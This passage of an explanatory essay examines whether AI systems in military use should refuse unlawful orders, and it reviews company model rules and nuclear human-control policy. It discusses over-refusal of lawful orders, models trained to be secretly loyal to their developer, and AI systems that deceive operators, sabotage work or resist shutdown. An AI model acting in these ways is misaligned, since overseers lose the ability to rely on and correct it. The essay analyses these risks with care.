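Whoever trains a model to refuse orders gains power, so a company that trains an army's AI systems decides in practice which orders they will refuse. This is a more serious form of the supplier's veto that the Pentagon has complained about, because a model's trained behavior is harder to inspect than a contract. A malicious developer could even train a model to be secretly loyal to it and disguise that loyalty as principled objection.

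Refusals would also often be mistaken. Suppose 1 order in 10,000 is unlawful, and a model refuses 99% of unlawful orders and 1% of lawful ones. It would refuse about 101 of every 10,000 orders, and about 100 of those refusals would be wrong. Officers would soon learn to treat a refusal as a fault and look for a way around it.

This is a good reason not to make a refusal final. The model could instead hold the order and send it for review to someone who neither gave it nor reports to the person who did, such as a judge or an inspector general. Review would be too slow for an order to shoot down a missile, but an order to seize a television station can usually wait an hour.

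What a model does after refusing also matters. A launch officer who refuses to turn the key withholds only their own help, and others can still act. In Bordne's account, Bassett went further and threatened to use force against an officer who wanted to obey. An AI system that openly declines an order is like the officer who doesn't turn the key. A system that deceives its operators, sabotages equipment or locks people out has begun to take control, and people may be unable to correct it if its judgment is wrong.

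### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, combines the two approaches. Anthropic notes in it that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people's help, and wants Claude to refuse such help as a soldier or official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is supposed to consider whether the person gaining power is using a fair process, remains accountable to courts or elections, and depends on secrecy. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control is one of the few things the constitution forbids absolutely.

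Under the same document, Claude may decline a task openly, as a conscientious objector would, but it must not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down or retrained. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and the company wrote that some specialized models do not fully fit it. It is therefore unclear which rules a model built for a military customer would follow.

OpenAI's Model Spec is less specific about coups. The versions from late 2025 tell models to comply with applicable laws, and rule out using them to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes. The document ranks instructions in what OpenAI calls a "chain of command", with the company's own rules above those of business customers and users, so a customer can't override OpenAI's rules by giving a contrary order.

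These rules are better than none, but each company writes, interprets and can change its own. Training also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several independent groups test whether models follow such rules, and that auditors examine the models and their training data for secret loyalties. They add that a developer's security should be strong enough to stop its own senior executives from using a version without safeguards. Otherwise, an executive could secretly retrain a model to obey illegitimate requests from Anthropic or OpenAI, despite the written rules.

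### Human control of nuclear decisions

For nuclear weapons, governments have begun to put in writing that people must stay involved. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, which became law the next month, makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of messages from command authorities and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution calling for human control of nuclear command systems that use AI.

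None of these comes with inspections or penalties. The Biden-Xi statement is not a treaty, and section 1638 states a policy but creates no offense. An officer or a member of Congress could still cite them against a plan to automate launches.

The wording protects less than it might seem to. A president is human, so a decision the president makes alone is under human control, which leaves Hering's question unanswered. The American policy also requires people to take part in carrying out the decision. But a single officer following on-screen instructions to turn a key would arguably satisfy it, even if AI had replaced everyone who used to ask the president questions. AI could also mislead the president before the decision, as Shanahan warns. A stronger rule would specify how many people must act, what information they must have and whether they may refuse.
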